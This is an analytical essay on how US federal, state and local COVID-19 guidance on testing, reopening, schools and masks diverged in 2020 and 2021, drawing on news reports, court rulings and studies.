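In August, a few clues suggested that the testing guidance had an unusual history. The CDC published it without new evidence. When reporters asked, a CDC spokesperson declined to comment and referred them to Giroir at HHS, according to The Hill's *CDC says asymptomatic people don’t need testing, draws criticism from experts* (2020). Then the CDC's director worded the advice differently from his agency's page. A careful reader could suspect interference, but couldn't know who had written which sentence, or that the advice to isolate had been removed between the final draft and publication. The public learned those details in 2022.

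States had good practical reasons not to wait, since they ran many of the testing sites and their contact tracers needed the results. The CDC's guidance was a recommendation, so they could keep their existing advice. Doing so was consistent with the CDC's text, because Redfield's exception told people to get tested if state or local officials recommended it. A New Yorker who got a test on the state's advice was therefore also following the CDC's guidance, though few people would have read it that way. People in states without clear advice of their own had only the CDC's "not necessarily" to help them decide whether to get tested.

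The distrust spread to the FDA. On September 24, Cuomo announced that New York would have its own experts review any COVID-19 vaccine that the federal government authorized, and California announced a similar review in October.

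## Reopening: how federal criteria, state orders and local rules came apart

White House officials had already overridden the CDC before the August testing guidance. In April, they published their own advice on lifting stay-at-home orders and held back the CDC's. Governors reopened on their own schedules while courts, legislators and mayors fought over who could set the rules.

### The federal criteria of April 16

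On April 16, 2020, the White House released guidelines for lifting restrictions in three phases. The law firm Crowell & Moring described them as a recommendation in a note to clients, *White House Issues Guidance on “Opening Up America Again”* (2020).

A state or region was supposed to meet the "gating criteria" in the White House's *Opening Up America Again* before starting each phase of reopening. Reports of flu-like and COVID-like symptoms both had to show a "downward trajectory" over 14 days. Either confirmed cases or the share of positive tests also had to show one, as long as the state wasn't testing less. Hospitals had to be able to treat every patient without crisis care and have a "robust" testing program for at-risk health workers. States were also responsible for testing people with symptoms and tracing their contacts.

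| Phase | Condition | What could open or resume | Limits that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Meet the criteria | Restaurants, cinemas, places of worship and gyms, with strict distancing | Bars and schools closed; no gatherings of more than 10 without precautions; little travel |
| Two | Meet them again, with no sign of a rebound | Schools, nonessential travel, bars with less standing room | No gatherings of more than 50 without precautions; no visits to nursing homes |
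| Three | Meet them a third time, with no sign of a rebound | Normal staffing at workplaces, visits to nursing homes | Some distancing in large venues |

The criteria gave governors a lot of discretion. They set no minimum size for the decline, so a state with thousands of new cases a day could meet them after a slight fall, while a state with a few dozen could fail after a slight rise. A state could meet them even while cases rose, as long as testing grew faster, because a falling share of positive tests was enough. State and local officials could also "tailor" the criteria to local circumstances.

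Even federal agencies had to interpret the criteria for themselves. Environmental Protection Agency analysts who used them to monitor conditions around the agency's offices had to choose a statistical test for "downward". They averaged the data over three days and counted a trend only if it was statistically significant, according to *Development of the United States Environmental Protection Agency’s Facilities Status Dashboard*.

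### How many states met the criteria

Twenty-seven states had loosened their restrictions by May 4, according to KFF's *Lifting Social Distancing Measures in America*. Three days later, *AP analysis* (Smith, Forster and Cassidy, 2020) reported that 17 states did not appear to meet the 14-day benchmark for cases or positive tests. Ten of those 17, including Ohio, Tennessee and Alabama, had begun to reopen or were about to, according to the version of the article in West Hawaii Today (2020). Georgia technically met the benchmark, although its cases and deaths had not steadily declined.

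Other counts found lower compliance with the federal criteria. The New York Times found that most reopening states failed them, according to the news summary in KFF Health News' *The tale of two New Mexico mayors highlights the growing chasm*. ProPublica tracked states daily on five measures derived from White House and CDC guidelines, including intensive care beds and tests per person. At one point Illinois was the only state that met all five, and 30 states met three or fewer, according to The National Memo's *Only one state has met federal criteria for reopening*.

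The Associated Press (AP) count is the closest to what the White House asked for. ProPublica's measures better show whether a state could control an outbreak, and few states were ready to do so. PBS's *Most states still fall short of recommended testing levels* reports that the AP also found 41 states, including Texas and Georgia, were testing too little to meet a benchmark from Harvard's Global Health Institute.

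When reporters asked President Trump about states that had reopened without meeting the benchmarks, he replied, "The governors have great power as to that, given by us." The governors' power did not come from him, and in his reply he did not urge them to follow his own criteria.

### The guide that the CDC could not publish

The April 16 guidelines gave restaurant owners and camp directors little practical help. CDC staff had written a more practical guide, with more than 60 pages of advice and flow charts, called "decision trees", for working out whether a place was ready to open. Staff suggested that restaurants space tables at least six feet apart and alert waiting customers by phone instead of handing out buzzers, according to MPR News' *Trump administration buries detailed CDC advice on reopening* (2020).

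CDC Director Robert Redfield emailed the guide to senior White House advisers on April 10, and three days later the agency sent it to the Office of Management and Budget for approval. On April 24 Redfield wrote that the CDC planned to post it "once approved". A budget official replied on April 27 that the documents "cannot go out as of right now". On April 30, the day before the CDC hoped to publish the guide, its chief of staff told colleagues that it would never be released. AP reporters reconstructed these events from internal emails in *Documents show top White House officials buried CDC report* (Fortune, 2020).

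On the morning of May 7, the AP reported that the administration had shelved the guide. Within hours, the White House ordered the CDC to resubmit every decision tree except the one for churches. The next day, press secretary Kayleigh McEnany told reporters that a "rogue employee" had leaked a draft that CDC director Robert Redfield had not approved, according to Axios' *Emails obtained by AP contradict White House line on CDC reopening guidance* (2020). Redfield then said in a statement that he wasn't comfortable releasing the guide because he had not seen a version with other agencies' comments.

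Redfield's statement is partly consistent with the emails, since the other agencies had not finished their review. McEnany's statement is inconsistent with them, because Redfield himself had asked for permission to post the guide.

Someone close to the Task Force told the AP that another reason the White House had avoided detailed advice for particular sectors was that the virus was affecting parts of the country differently. That is a sensible reason not to set a single national reopening date, but it doesn't explain why restaurants in Ohio and Oregon would need different advice on spacing tables.

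States that contacted the CDC directly could still get guidance the White House had not released, so how much help a state received depended partly on whether it asked. The CDC published six short decision trees on May 14 and a longer document a few days later. According to Ballotpedia's *Documenting America's path to recovery* (2020), 23 states had ended their stay-at-home orders by May 15.

### The President and the protests

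On April 15, 2020, thousands of people, many in their cars, protested at Michigan's capitol against the governor's stay-at-home order. President Trump released the federal criteria the next day. On April 17, he wrote "LIBERATE MINNESOTA!" on Twitter, followed by similar messages about Michigan and Virginia. All three states had Democratic governors. Daily cases were still rising in Minnesota and Virginia, so neither state met his criteria for phase one. When a reporter asked that evening whether the three states should lift their orders, Trump said no, but called some of their rules too tough.

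The following week Trump criticized Brian Kemp, the Republican governor of Georgia, for opening too soon. Kemp planned to let hair salons and tattoo parlors open on April 24, and Trump said he strongly disagreed because the plan violated phase one. Supporters looking for the President's view on whether states should wait could find him taking both sides within a week.

### Wisconsin's order and the county that kept it

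On April 16, Andrea Palm, the acting health secretary appointed by Wisconsin's Democratic governor, Tony Evers, extended the state's stay-at-home order. The extension, Order 28, would have run until May 26, and anyone who broke it risked 30 days in jail, a $250 fine or both. On April 20 she added Wisconsin's own gating criteria for easing the order. The Republican-controlled legislature sued the next day.

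The case depended on whether the order was a "rule". Under Wisconsin law, a state agency's "general order of general application" is a rule if it has the force of law, and the agency must issue rules through a procedure that involves the legislature. Palm argued that her order was not of general application because it responded to one situation for a limited time. She added that the communicable disease law let her department issue a "rule or order" for the whole state, and that the word "order" would be redundant if every statewide order were a rule.

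On May 13, 2020, in *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm*, four of the Wisconsin Supreme Court's seven justices rejected Palm's argument that her order was not a rule. They reasoned that it was a rule because it applied to everyone in the state, including people who arrived after she signed it. They also held that she lacked the statutory authority to confine people to their homes, forbid travel or close businesses. The ruling took effect at once but left schools closed.

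The justices declined to consider whether the order was arbitrary, so they did not rule on whether staying home was good health advice. But some bars filled up that night. ABA Journal's *Wisconsin Supreme Court strikes down state stay-at-home order issued by health official* reports that Evers told the Chicago Tribune that passing new rules could take weeks, and that by then the "ship may have sailed". He and the legislature never agreed on a replacement.

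The law firm Ogletree Deakins noted that local officials rushed to issue their own orders, which left businesses uncertain about how to operate. Some counties withdrew theirs within days because their lawyers doubted the orders would hold up in court. Dane County, which includes the state capital, Madison, adopted the text of Order 28 with two definitions changed. Axley's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Invalidates Safer at Home Order* warned that some of the legal problems in the state's order might also affect local orders.

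Dane County later adopted a phased reopening plan and began requiring masks indoors in July 2020, before the state did. Residents challenged the county health officer's powers, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld in July 2022 in *Becker v. Dane County*, again by four votes to three. Justice Jill Karofsky, who wrote the decision, had by then replaced a member of the majority in *Palm*. Before the ruling, county residents had spent two years under local rules that a court might have struck down at any time.

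### Georgia's governor and Atlanta's mayor

Kemp's orders barred Georgia's cities from setting rules stricter or looser than the state's. Atlanta's mayor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, required masks in the city anyway on July 8, 2020. Kemp suspended local mask orders across the state on July 15 and sued Bottoms and the city council the next day. He asked the court to stop her from enforcing her mask order and from telling the press that she had the power to impose stricter rules than his.

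A judge sent the two sides to mediation, and Kemp dropped the suit on August 13. Two days later he allowed cities and counties to require masks on their own property if their county had at least 100 new cases per 100,000 people over two weeks. They could require masks in a private business only if the owner agreed, and fines could not exceed $50. No court decided whether Bottoms had acted legally.

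Both of them wanted people to wear masks. Kemp had toured the state that month to encourage mask wearing but thought people would wear them without an order. The lawsuit still made it easy to mistake him for an opponent of masks. The two could have issued a joint statement that urged masks and acknowledged the legal dispute without either giving up their position.

### The state compacts

Some governors tried to coordinate with one another. On April 13, seven northeastern states, from Delaware to Massachusetts, agreed to plan their reopening together, and California, Oregon and Washington formed a similar pact. Seven Midwestern states followed on April 16. In its guidelines, the White House also encouraged governors to work regionally.

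The agreements were not binding. In the Northeast, each governor appointed a health official, an economic official and a chief of staff to a working group. New York, New Jersey, Connecticut and Delaware coordinated the opening of their beaches for Memorial Day weekend, and in June New York, New Jersey and Connecticut announced the same 14-day quarantine for travelers from badly hit states.

Reopening rules in the Midwestern states diverged within weeks. Indiana began to reopen on May 4, while Illinois kept its stay-at-home order until the end of the month and Michigan until June 1. A court struck down Wisconsin's order. In late May, someone from Chicago could eat inside a restaurant in Indiana or drink in a bar in Wisconsin, but could do neither indoors in Chicago.

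### How one state's rules affected others

In *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, Holtz, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measured how much stay-at-home orders changed movement in other places. They used location data from tens of millions of phones in 2,502 counties between March 1 and April 18, 2020. They measured the ties between counties by pre-pandemic visits and Facebook friendships.

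Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares how movement changed in places that adopted an order with how it changed over the same days in places that had not. They then added the orders of connected counties to the comparison. In simplified form, the model is:

movement in a county on a given day = a × (its own order) + b × (share of its visitors' home counties under orders) + c × (share of its Facebook friends' counties under orders) + weather + fixed county and day effects + error

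The fixed effects remove lasting differences between counties and nationwide changes on a given day. When the researchers ignored other counties, an order seemed to cut the number of places people visited by 6.0 percent. When they accounted for geographically connected counties, the county's own order cut it by 4.0 percent, and orders in half of those counties cut it by another 2.3 percent. Part of the apparent effect of a local order therefore came from orders elsewhere.

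The effect was larger when the analysis included Facebook ties. If all other states adopted orders, people in the remaining state would visit 13 percent fewer places. Orders in just over a third of a state's peers, weighted by how closely connected they were, reduced movement as much as the state's own order. Some of the strongest ties were between distant states. Florida's movement depended more on New York's policy than on any other state's, a link that a compact of neighboring states would miss.

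People crossed borders to avoid closures, but the effect was small. When only one of two counties had a closure order, travel from it to the open county rose by 0.55 percent, a result at the edge of statistical significance. *The unintended consequences of inconsistent closure policies and mobility restrictions during epidemics* reports that people made fewer trips overall after state closures but traveled farther to reach some kinds of places. Its mathematical model also suggests that under some conditions closures can produce more infections than no closures, locally or nearby.

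To test whether people were copying their friends, Holtz and colleagues used events such as bad weather in the friends' counties, which would keep the friends at home without directly affecting anyone elsewhere. When friends visited 3.0 percent fewer places because of such events, people visited 5.6 percent fewer. I would not expect people to react more strongly than the friends they are copying, so I trust the direction of this estimate more than its size.

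The researchers also built a model in which each state weighs the cost of restrictions against the cost of missing its target for reducing movement. In the model, states that acted alone were up to 69 percent worse off than states that coordinated. That figure measures the model's "utility", not deaths or dollars, and depends on the costs the researchers assumed.

The study measured movement, not infections, and did not control for local hospitalizations or deaths, which may have influenced when officials acted. Several of the researchers had worked for Facebook, and two received a grant from the company while the paper was under review. The data end two days after the White House released its criteria, so the study covers closing but not reopening. It is good evidence that states' rules affected each other, but weaker evidence of the harm from uncoordinated reopening.

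### The case for different rules in different places

In April 2020, New York City's hospitals were full while many rural counties had few cases, and closing both for the same length of time would have hurt the rural counties a lot for little benefit. Local officials also answer to the people harmed by closures. In *Effectiveness of COVID-19 shelter-in-place orders varied by state*, Feyman, Bor and colleagues (2020) estimated that the orders reduced movement by 12 percentage points nationally, with state estimates ranging from a 35-point fall to an 11-point rise. An order to stay home is unlikely to make people go out more, so some of that range is probably noise.

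Accountability has a limit, however. Florida's voters could replace their governor but not New York's, whose orders affected how much they moved around.

Places can also have different rules without disagreeing about the reasons for them. On May 15, New York State let the five regions that met its criteria begin to reopen and kept the rest, including New York City, closed. Daily cases in the state stayed below 2,000 through July 20, down from a peak above 10,000, according to *Determining the Efficacy of Various Governmental Interventions*. The regional plan may not have caused the drop, since the spring wave was already fading when it began. But because the state used the same criteria everywhere, residents could get one consistent explanation of why Syracuse had opened before Brooklyn.

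Gallup, New Mexico, was under stricter rules than the rest of the state in early May. The governor sent state troopers to block the roads into the city, and the new mayor was relieved by the closure because the outbreak had overwhelmed local hospitals.

In Florida, some people involved in the COVID-19 response attributed differences between states' rules to politics. Waldman, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating distrust and competing priorities during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analyzed interviews from 2021 and 2022 with 27 of them, including health officials, legislators and hotel industry leaders. One hospitality leader said the public questioned whether states based their decisions "on good information [or] political philosophy". Some academics and health officials thought Republican governors had rejected evidence for political gain, while some legislators and hospitality leaders thought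 Democratic governors had imposed excessive rules to retaliate against their opponents.

The interviewees also described how the state made its reasons harder to check. Early in the pandemic, Florida's health department published detailed daily data on a dashboard, which it later took down. One official said that staff escorted the state surgeon general out of a 2020 meeting after he suggested people might need masks into the next year, and that he never took part in a public meeting again.

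These are the impressions of officials and industry leaders, nearly half of them from the health department, so they can't show how many Floridians lost trust or why. Their suggestions also conflict, because they wanted leaders to settle disagreements in private and give a consistent message, but also wanted health officials to be free to contradict the governor. Florida had already tried keeping its surgeon general quiet, and one legislator called being unable to question him in the middle of a pandemic "beyond frustrating".

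## Schools: how the CDC, pediatricians, unions and the White House contested the advice

Most US school buildings closed in March 2020, and over the summer about 13,000 public school districts had to decide whether to reopen them. The White House's April criteria gave them little guidance beyond placing schools in phase two. Experts generally agreed that schools should aim to reopen in person, according to *Operational Considerations on the American Academy of Pediatrics Guidance*, a Stanford summary of a journal article. But the organizations advising districts differed in how they weighed the harm of infection against the harm of keeping children at home.

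### Two ways of counting the risk

The CDC's *Considerations for Schools*, dated May 19, 2020, ranked ways of teaching by the risk of spreading the virus. Virtual classes carried the lowest risk, small classes with students six feet apart carried more, and full-sized classes without spacing carried the most. The ranking was correct, since virtual classes can't spread the virus, but it didn't include what children lose when schools close. The CDC recommended placing desks six feet apart "when feasible" and let schools decide whether to adopt any of its suggestions.

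The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US children's doctors, published *COVID-19 Planning Considerations* on June 25, 2020. The academy urged schools instead to begin planning with "a goal of having students physically present in school". It warned that long closures made it harder to notice abuse, depression and suicidal thoughts, and that some children had lost meals. It also cited evidence that children were less likely than adults to become seriously ill and might be less likely to spread the virus.

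The American Academy of Pediatrics said that three feet between students might protect them nearly as well as six, particularly if they wore masks. Many schools could keep students six feet apart only by sending some of them home, so the Academy asked districts to weigh the benefit of the extra three feet against the harm of remote learning. It still advised adults to stay six feet apart where possible.

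Better data on the virus could have narrowed this disagreement but not ended it, because districts also had to decide how much infection to accept to keep schools open. Pediatricians treated the children whom closures harmed, while the teachers' unions represented adults, who were at greater risk from the virus than their students.

### The President enters the dispute

On July 6, President Trump tweeted that schools must open in the fall. The Academy's president, Sally Goza, joined him at a White House event on July 7. The same day, six groups representing educators and parents complained that the White House and the CDC had offered "at best conflicting guidance", according to the National Education Association (2020), the largest teachers' union. On July 8, Trump tweeted against the CDC's school guidelines and threatened to cut off funding for schools that stayed closed. Vice President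 Pence said the CDC would issue new documents because the President didn't want the guidance to be "too tough". The next day, CDC Director Redfield said the agency would add documents but not revise its guidelines.

The administration had repeatedly cited the American Academy of Pediatrics' advice, according to Chalkbeat's *Pediatricians distance themselves from Trump’s school reopening push in new statement* (2020). On July 10 the Academy responded with a joint statement, *Science and community circumstances must guide decision-making; funding is critical*, which the National Education Association, the American Federation of Teachers and the national superintendents' association also signed. The groups wanted children back in school, but said that health agencies must make recommendations "based on evidence, not politics" and called the threat to withhold money misguided.

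The Academy had not withdrawn its June advice. The joint statement put more emphasis on local conditions and funding, which were both compatible with aiming for in-person school. But a parent who saw Goza at the White House on Tuesday and read the joint statement on Friday could easily have concluded that pediatricians had changed their minds.

On July 23 the CDC published several new documents, including *The Importance of Reopening America's Schools this Fall* (2020), which opened with the low risk to children and the harms of closing schools. It noted that 64 children had died of COVID-19, fewer than had died of flu in any of the previous five seasons. This comparison was weak evidence for reopening, because most schools had been closed for much of the pandemic.

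The CDC's *Preparing K-12 School Administrators for a Safe Return to School* (2020), published the same day, was more cautious and called the evidence on whether reopening increased spread "mixed". Denmark had seen a slight rise in cases followed by a steady decline, while Israel had seen outbreaks in schools. The CDC asked administrators to consider local transmission but gave no case rate at which schools should close, and it referred them to its May guidance for details. A district could find support on the CDC's website both for opening fully and for treating full classes as the highest risk.

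Redfield said the recommendations were the CDC's own, although the White House had seen the documents, according to CIDRAP's *CDC urges in-person learning for schools*. In September, The New York Times reported that White House officials had pressed the agency for weeks. According to Vice's summary of that report, *The White House Reportedly Pressured the CDC to Downplay COVID Risk*, text from a federal mental health agency went into the July documents, and Trump's aides had what amounted to a veto. Redfield's account and the Times report can both be partly true, as with the testing guidance in August.

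### The February 2021 strategy

The CDC's next major revision came under President Biden, who had promised to reopen most elementary and middle schools within 100 days. On February 3, 2021, the new CDC director, Rochelle Walensky, said schools could reopen safely before all teachers had been vaccinated. The White House press secretary then said Walensky had been speaking in her personal capacity. On February 12, the CDC's *Operational Strategy for K-12 Schools through Phased Mitigation* (2021) repeated Walensky's point as official guidance.

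Flaherty and Tatum (2021) noted in *What the CDC says about reopening schools safely* that the CDC's strategy was the first federal guidance to spell out how schools could reopen based on local conditions. The CDC sorted counties into four levels by weekly new cases per 100,000 people and by the share of positive tests. If the two measures pointed to different levels, schools were to use the higher one. The top level, red, began at 100 cases or 10 percent positive tests.

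At the two lowest levels, schools could open fully. At the third, they were to use hybrid teaching, in which students typically take turns attending in person. At the highest level, red, elementary schools could stay hybrid, but middle and high schools were to teach online unless they strictly followed every precaution and had few cases. Middle and high schools that offered weekly screening tests could also be hybrid.

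The country was then recording roughly 200 new cases per 100,000 people a week, twice the red threshold. As a result, most older students lived in places where the CDC's default advice was to stay online, even though the agency emphasized that every school had a way to open. The ABC Science Collaborative's *What the CDC School Reopening Strategy Means for Superintendents* (2021), which drew on conversations with hundreds of superintendents, still found that clear choices for carrying out national guidelines were helpful.

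### Did a teachers' union shape the guidance?

In May 2021 the New York Post reported on emails that Americans for Public Trust, a conservative watchdog group, had obtained through a public records request. The emails showed that the American Federation of Teachers, the second-largest teachers' union, had commented on the February strategy before the CDC published it. The union had supported Biden's campaign, and White House staff were on some of them.

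Two of the union's suggestions appeared in the final text almost unchanged. One was a warning that the CDC might need to update the guidance if a new variant increased transmission, which added little because the CDC had already promised to revise its advice as evidence changed. The other was that schools offer remote work or other options to staff who lived with someone at high risk. In May 2020 the CDC had recommended such options only for staff at higher risk. Extending them to more staff could make it harder for a district to find enough teachers.

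The CDC and the White House defended the exchange as ordinary consultation with people the guidance affected. Republican members of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis disagreed in a 2022 report, citing testimony from the CDC's Henry Walke that the agency did not usually share draft guidance with outside groups.

Walke's testimony is good evidence that the union had unusual access, but there is less evidence that the union changed what most districts were told to do. The strictest parts of the strategy were older than the emails. The six-foot distance dated from May 2020, and the CDC (2021) compared its old and new case thresholds and described them as similar. In September 2020, under Trump, its highest risk category began above 200 cases per 100,000 over 14 days, the same rate as the new threshold of 100 over seven days. The strategy added a recommended way of teaching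 for each risk level, but the emails don't establish that the union was responsible for it. The union also failed to stop the CDC from relaxing the distance rule five weeks later.

However, emails can't rule out influence through phone calls or meetings. The CDC could have answered much of the criticism in advance by naming the groups that had seen the draft and publishing their comments.

### From six feet to three

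The WHO had recommended a distance of at least one meter, about three feet, throughout the pandemic. Massachusetts let school districts choose between three feet and six. A study by van den Berg and colleagues, published in March 2021, compared infections in 251 districts with about 537,000 students. The student infection rate was 11 percent lower in districts that allowed three feet than in those that required six. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 41 percent lower to 34 percent higher. Nearly all the districts required masks, so the study doesn't show that three feet is enough without them.

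On March 19 the CDC reduced the recommended distance between students in classrooms to three feet. Middle and high schools at the red level needed six feet unless they could keep students in separate groups all day. Adults still had to stay six feet apart. In a letter to the administration, the American Federation of Teachers said the evidence had not convinced it.

However, the CDC's *Operational Strategy for K-12 Schools through Phased Prevention* (2021) kept six feet in the definition of a close contact. Unvaccinated students who sat closer than that to an infected classmate for 15 minutes still had to quarantine, even if everyone wore masks. A student in the middle of a room has eight classmates within that range when desks are three feet apart in every direction, and none when they are six feet apart. Schools using three-foot spacing could therefore bring more students back but might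 have to send more home after each infection.

### One district under each set of advice

Suppose a district has 10,000 students, half of them in elementary school. Its county has 200,000 people and recorded 240 new cases in the past week, or 120 per 100,000. That rate puts the county at the red level even if only 6 percent of its tests are positive. The district's buildings are closed, and it offers no screening tests. Its classrooms can hold a full class with students three feet apart but only half a class at six feet. The last column is based on these assumptions.

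| Advice | What it meant for the district | Students in class on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| CDC, May 2020 | Six feet when feasible; no case threshold | 5,000 if it kept six feet; otherwise a local choice |
| American Academy of Pediatrics, June 2020 | Aim to bring everyone back, with desks three to six feet apart; adjust to local spread | Up to 10,000 |
| CDC, July 2020 | Give schools priority; consider local spread, with no threshold | A local choice |
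| CDC, February 2021 | Elementary schools hybrid; older students online by default | 2,500 |
| CDC, March 2021 | Three feet in elementary schools; three for older students in separate groups, otherwise six | 7,500 to 10,000 |

Between February and March, the number of students the district could bring in at least tripled, though its case rate had not changed. The February advice also let a high school that was already open stay open if it took strict precautions and had few cases, so two neighboring districts with the same case rate could reasonably make different decisions.

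### What predicted which schools opened

Eleven of the 15 largest districts had already chosen to start the year online when the CDC released its July documents, according to CIDRAP. Researchers later compared districts to see what influenced these decisions.

Hartney and Finger, in *Politics, Markets, and Pandemics*, compared the fall 2020 plans of about 10,000 school districts with the local 2016 presidential vote, union strength, case rates and competition from private schools. Party vote and union strength explained the plans far better than case rates did. Districts with more Trump voters were more likely to open in person, and districts with stronger unions were less likely to.

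DeAngelis and Makridis, in *Are School Reopening Decisions Related to Union Influence?*, studied 835 districts that enrolled about 38 percent of public school students. Right-to-work laws weaken unions, and in their models, districts in states without these laws were about 14 percentage points less likely to open in person. They found no consistent link between reopening decisions and the risk from COVID-19.

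It is hard to isolate the effect of unions in these studies because the places they compare also differ in other ways. Strong unions are concentrated in Democratic states and large cities, where parents may have been more cautious whatever the union wanted. In a CDC survey from July 2020, 62 percent of white parents agreed that schools should reopen for all students, compared with 46 percent of Black parents and 50 percent of Hispanic parents. Kurmann and Lalé, who combined school schedules with cellphone data on visits to schools, found less in-person learning in schools with more nonwhite students and in richer, better-educated areas. Regional differences in politics, vaccination, unionization and local job markets explained much of this pattern.

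The weak link between case rates and districts' decisions suggests that districts did not closely follow advice to base those decisions on local transmission. Federal advice may still have had an effect, but comparing districts can't show whether different guidance would have opened or closed more schools overall, because every district received the same CDC guidance.

The advice may also have influenced schools through the unions. In July 2020 the American Federation of Teachers called the CDC "our blueprint" for reopening. A strong union could use the six-foot recommendation in negotiations, while a district with a weak union could ignore it. If so, part of the effect the studies attribute to union strength would be the effect of CDC advice in places where a union could insist on it.

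### Were the pediatricians right?

Later test scores support the Academy's concern about remote learning. Jack, Halloran, Okun and Oster compared state test results in 11 states before the pandemic and in spring 2021. The share of students who passed in math fell by about 13 percentage points on average. The drop was about 13 points smaller in fully in-person districts than in nearby fully remote ones. Some of that gap may reflect other differences between the districts' families.

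The CDC's attention to local transmission also has some support. Goldhaber, Imberman and colleagues found that in-person schooling in Michigan and Washington State did not measurably increase the spread of the virus where case rates were low, but may have done so where they were high. Neither result settles how much infection a community should have accepted to keep its schools open. The six-foot rule is harder to defend, because by late 2020 some Massachusetts districts had used three feet for months, and the longer distance was keeping many students at home.

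## Two abrupt CDC changes in 2021: masks for the vaccinated and five-day isolation

By 2021, governors based mask orders on CDC recommendations, shops posted those recommendations on signs, and employers used them to decide how long infected workers stayed home. When the CDC abruptly changed its advice, some of them adopted the new version and others kept the old one, so the public received conflicting advice.

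The CDC abruptly changed its guidance twice in 2021. In May, it told vaccinated people they could take off their masks, and in December, it cut the isolation period for infected people from ten days to five.

### May 13: masks off for the vaccinated

In late April, the CDC relaxed its mask advice for vaccinated people outdoors. Sixteen days later, on May 13, CDC Director Rochelle Walensky announced at a briefing that fully vaccinated people could join indoor and outdoor activities "large or small, without wearing a mask or physical distancing" (White House, 2021).

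The written version was more limited. CDC's *Interim Public Health Recommendations for Fully Vaccinated People* (2021) defined "fully vaccinated" as two weeks past the last dose and still called for masks on public transportation and in prisons and homeless shelters. Hospitals had separate rules. Vaccinated people also had to keep wearing masks wherever a law, local rule or business required them.

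Walensky cited three studies. In Israel, among more than 5,000 health workers, vaccination was 97 percent effective against symptomatic infection and 86 percent effective against asymptomatic infection. In the United States, it was 90 percent effective against any infection among nearly 4,000 health workers, and 94 percent effective against hospitalization in a study of 24 hospitals. She added that vaccinated people who got infected tended to carry less virus, and that national cases had dropped by a third in two weeks.

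This was good evidence, and the advice was sound for a vaccinated person deciding whether to wear a mask in May 2021, but it was weaker as advice for a whole country. The variants Walensky discussed were already common in the United States or well studied, but the WHO had classified the one later named Delta as a variant of concern only three days earlier. The CDC wrote that it was still investigating how well vaccines worked against emerging variants. The policy also assumed that unvaccinated people would keep wearing masks. About 54 percent of adults were not yet fully vaccinated, and children under 12 were not eligible for vaccination.

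The CDC could have waited a few weeks. Linsey Marr, who studies virus transmission at Virginia Tech, suggested waiting until around July 1, when everyone over 11 who wanted the vaccine would have had time to get it. The CDC could also have tied the advice to local case rates, as it did in July.

### Who knew beforehand

Walensky made her decision on Wednesday, May 12, according to Bloomberg News' *CDC's big mask change went from science to secret to surprise* (2021). She told the health secretary that afternoon and the White House at about 9 p.m. She and other health officials gave television interviews that evening without hinting at the change. President Biden, who had urged the country to stay vigilant on Monday, celebrated in the Rose Garden without a mask on Thursday afternoon.

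Governors learned of the CDC's mask change from the news. Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia had statewide mask orders that day (Flaherty and Haslett, 2021, *Surprise! CDC reversal on masks leaves states, businesses scrambling*). New Hampshire's governor, Chris Sununu, called the agency's messaging "inconsistent, convoluted, and ever changing".

After the testing guidance of August 2020, the CDC had reason to keep its decision secret, to show that the White House was not writing its advice. The press secretary stressed that the decision was Walensky's alone. But the CDC could have kept the White House out of the decision and still told governors, retailers and other federal agencies a few days before the announcement. In BuzzFeed News' *Basically Everyone Is Mad At The CDC*, Cynthia Baur, who spent 20 years in federal health agencies, said the CDC would normally check new guidance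 with states and with other agencies, such as the one that regulates workplace safety.

At the briefing, reporters asked what the change meant for schools, workplaces and planes. Walensky replied that masks were still required for travel and that the CDC would update its other guidance later. She told NPR the same day that the agency now had to "comb all of our guidance". School principals and camp directors therefore had new advice for vaccinated people while the guidance for schools and camps was still the old version.

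Bloomberg also reported that Walensky called one study pivotal to her decision. The study found the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines 94 percent effective against symptomatic illness in health workers. The CDC released it on Friday, the day after the announcement.

### The honor system

The new advice was easy for vaccinated people to follow but hard for shops to apply, because staff could not tell which unmasked customers were vaccinated. Shops could require everyone to wear a mask, ask for proof of vaccination or trust people to be honest.

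Two days after the announcement, CVS and Target still required masks, while Trader Joe's and Starbucks let vaccinated customers go without. The United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), a union of 1.3 million workers, asked whether staff who had been acting as the "mask police" would now have to be the "vaccination police". In UFCW's *Grocery and Retail CEOs Ending COVID Mask Rules for Vaccinated* (2021), its president, Marc Perrone, explained that workers had been able to assume an unmasked shopper was probably unvaccinated and keep their distance. Now, he said, it was "virtually impossible to tell who is and is not vaccinated". The union National Nurses United condemned the guidance as dangerous and also objected that vaccinated people no longer needed a test after an exposure.

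States also diverged. Maine's governor said she was anxious to hear how anyone could tell vaccinated and unvaccinated people apart, then adopted the CDC's advice as state policy the next day. New York adopted it and required proof of vaccination at some venues. California waited until June 15. In Texas, the governor barred most local governments from requiring masks on May 18, and two days later Iowa passed a law against school mask requirements. Both states might have acted without the CDC's change, but it made their measures easier to defend.

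### What the public did after May 13

The best behavioral evidence comes from Marion County, Indiana, which includes Indianapolis. For *Indoor Public Mask-Wearing Behavior Changes* (Vest, Cash-Goldwasser and colleagues, 2021), trained observers recorded mask-wearing among 76,100 people in 907 sessions at 34 indoor sites from November 2020 to the end of May 2021. They counted a mask as worn correctly only if it covered the nose, mouth and chin. The researchers then compared each site with itself over time, adjusting for factors such as crowding and time of day.

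Correct mask wearing fell by 12.3 percentage points after the CDC's announcement, even though the county had its own mask order with fines throughout the study and the CDC had told vaccinated people to obey such orders. The CDC's recommendation apparently had more effect than the end of Indiana's statewide order in April, after which the researchers found no clear change in mask wearing. Many shoppers probably heard that vaccinated people could take off their masks and missed the exception for local rules.

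The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 23 points. Without the adjustments, the drop was 10 points and not statistically significant. The study had no comparison county and ended 18 days after the announcement. The researchers could not tell who was vaccinated, so the drop may have been mostly among people the advice was meant for.

Polls from the time differ on whether Americans wore masks less after the CDC's change. YouGov's *CDC's rules changed, Americans' behavior has not* found that 47 percent of Americans always wore a mask outside the home, the same as a week earlier, and that 55 percent of fully vaccinated people still did. But self-reported mask use fell from 90 percent in March to 78 percent in June, according to JPHMP Direct, a public health journal's website. That drop began before the CDC's change and continued while case numbers were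 falling, so the change can't explain all of it.

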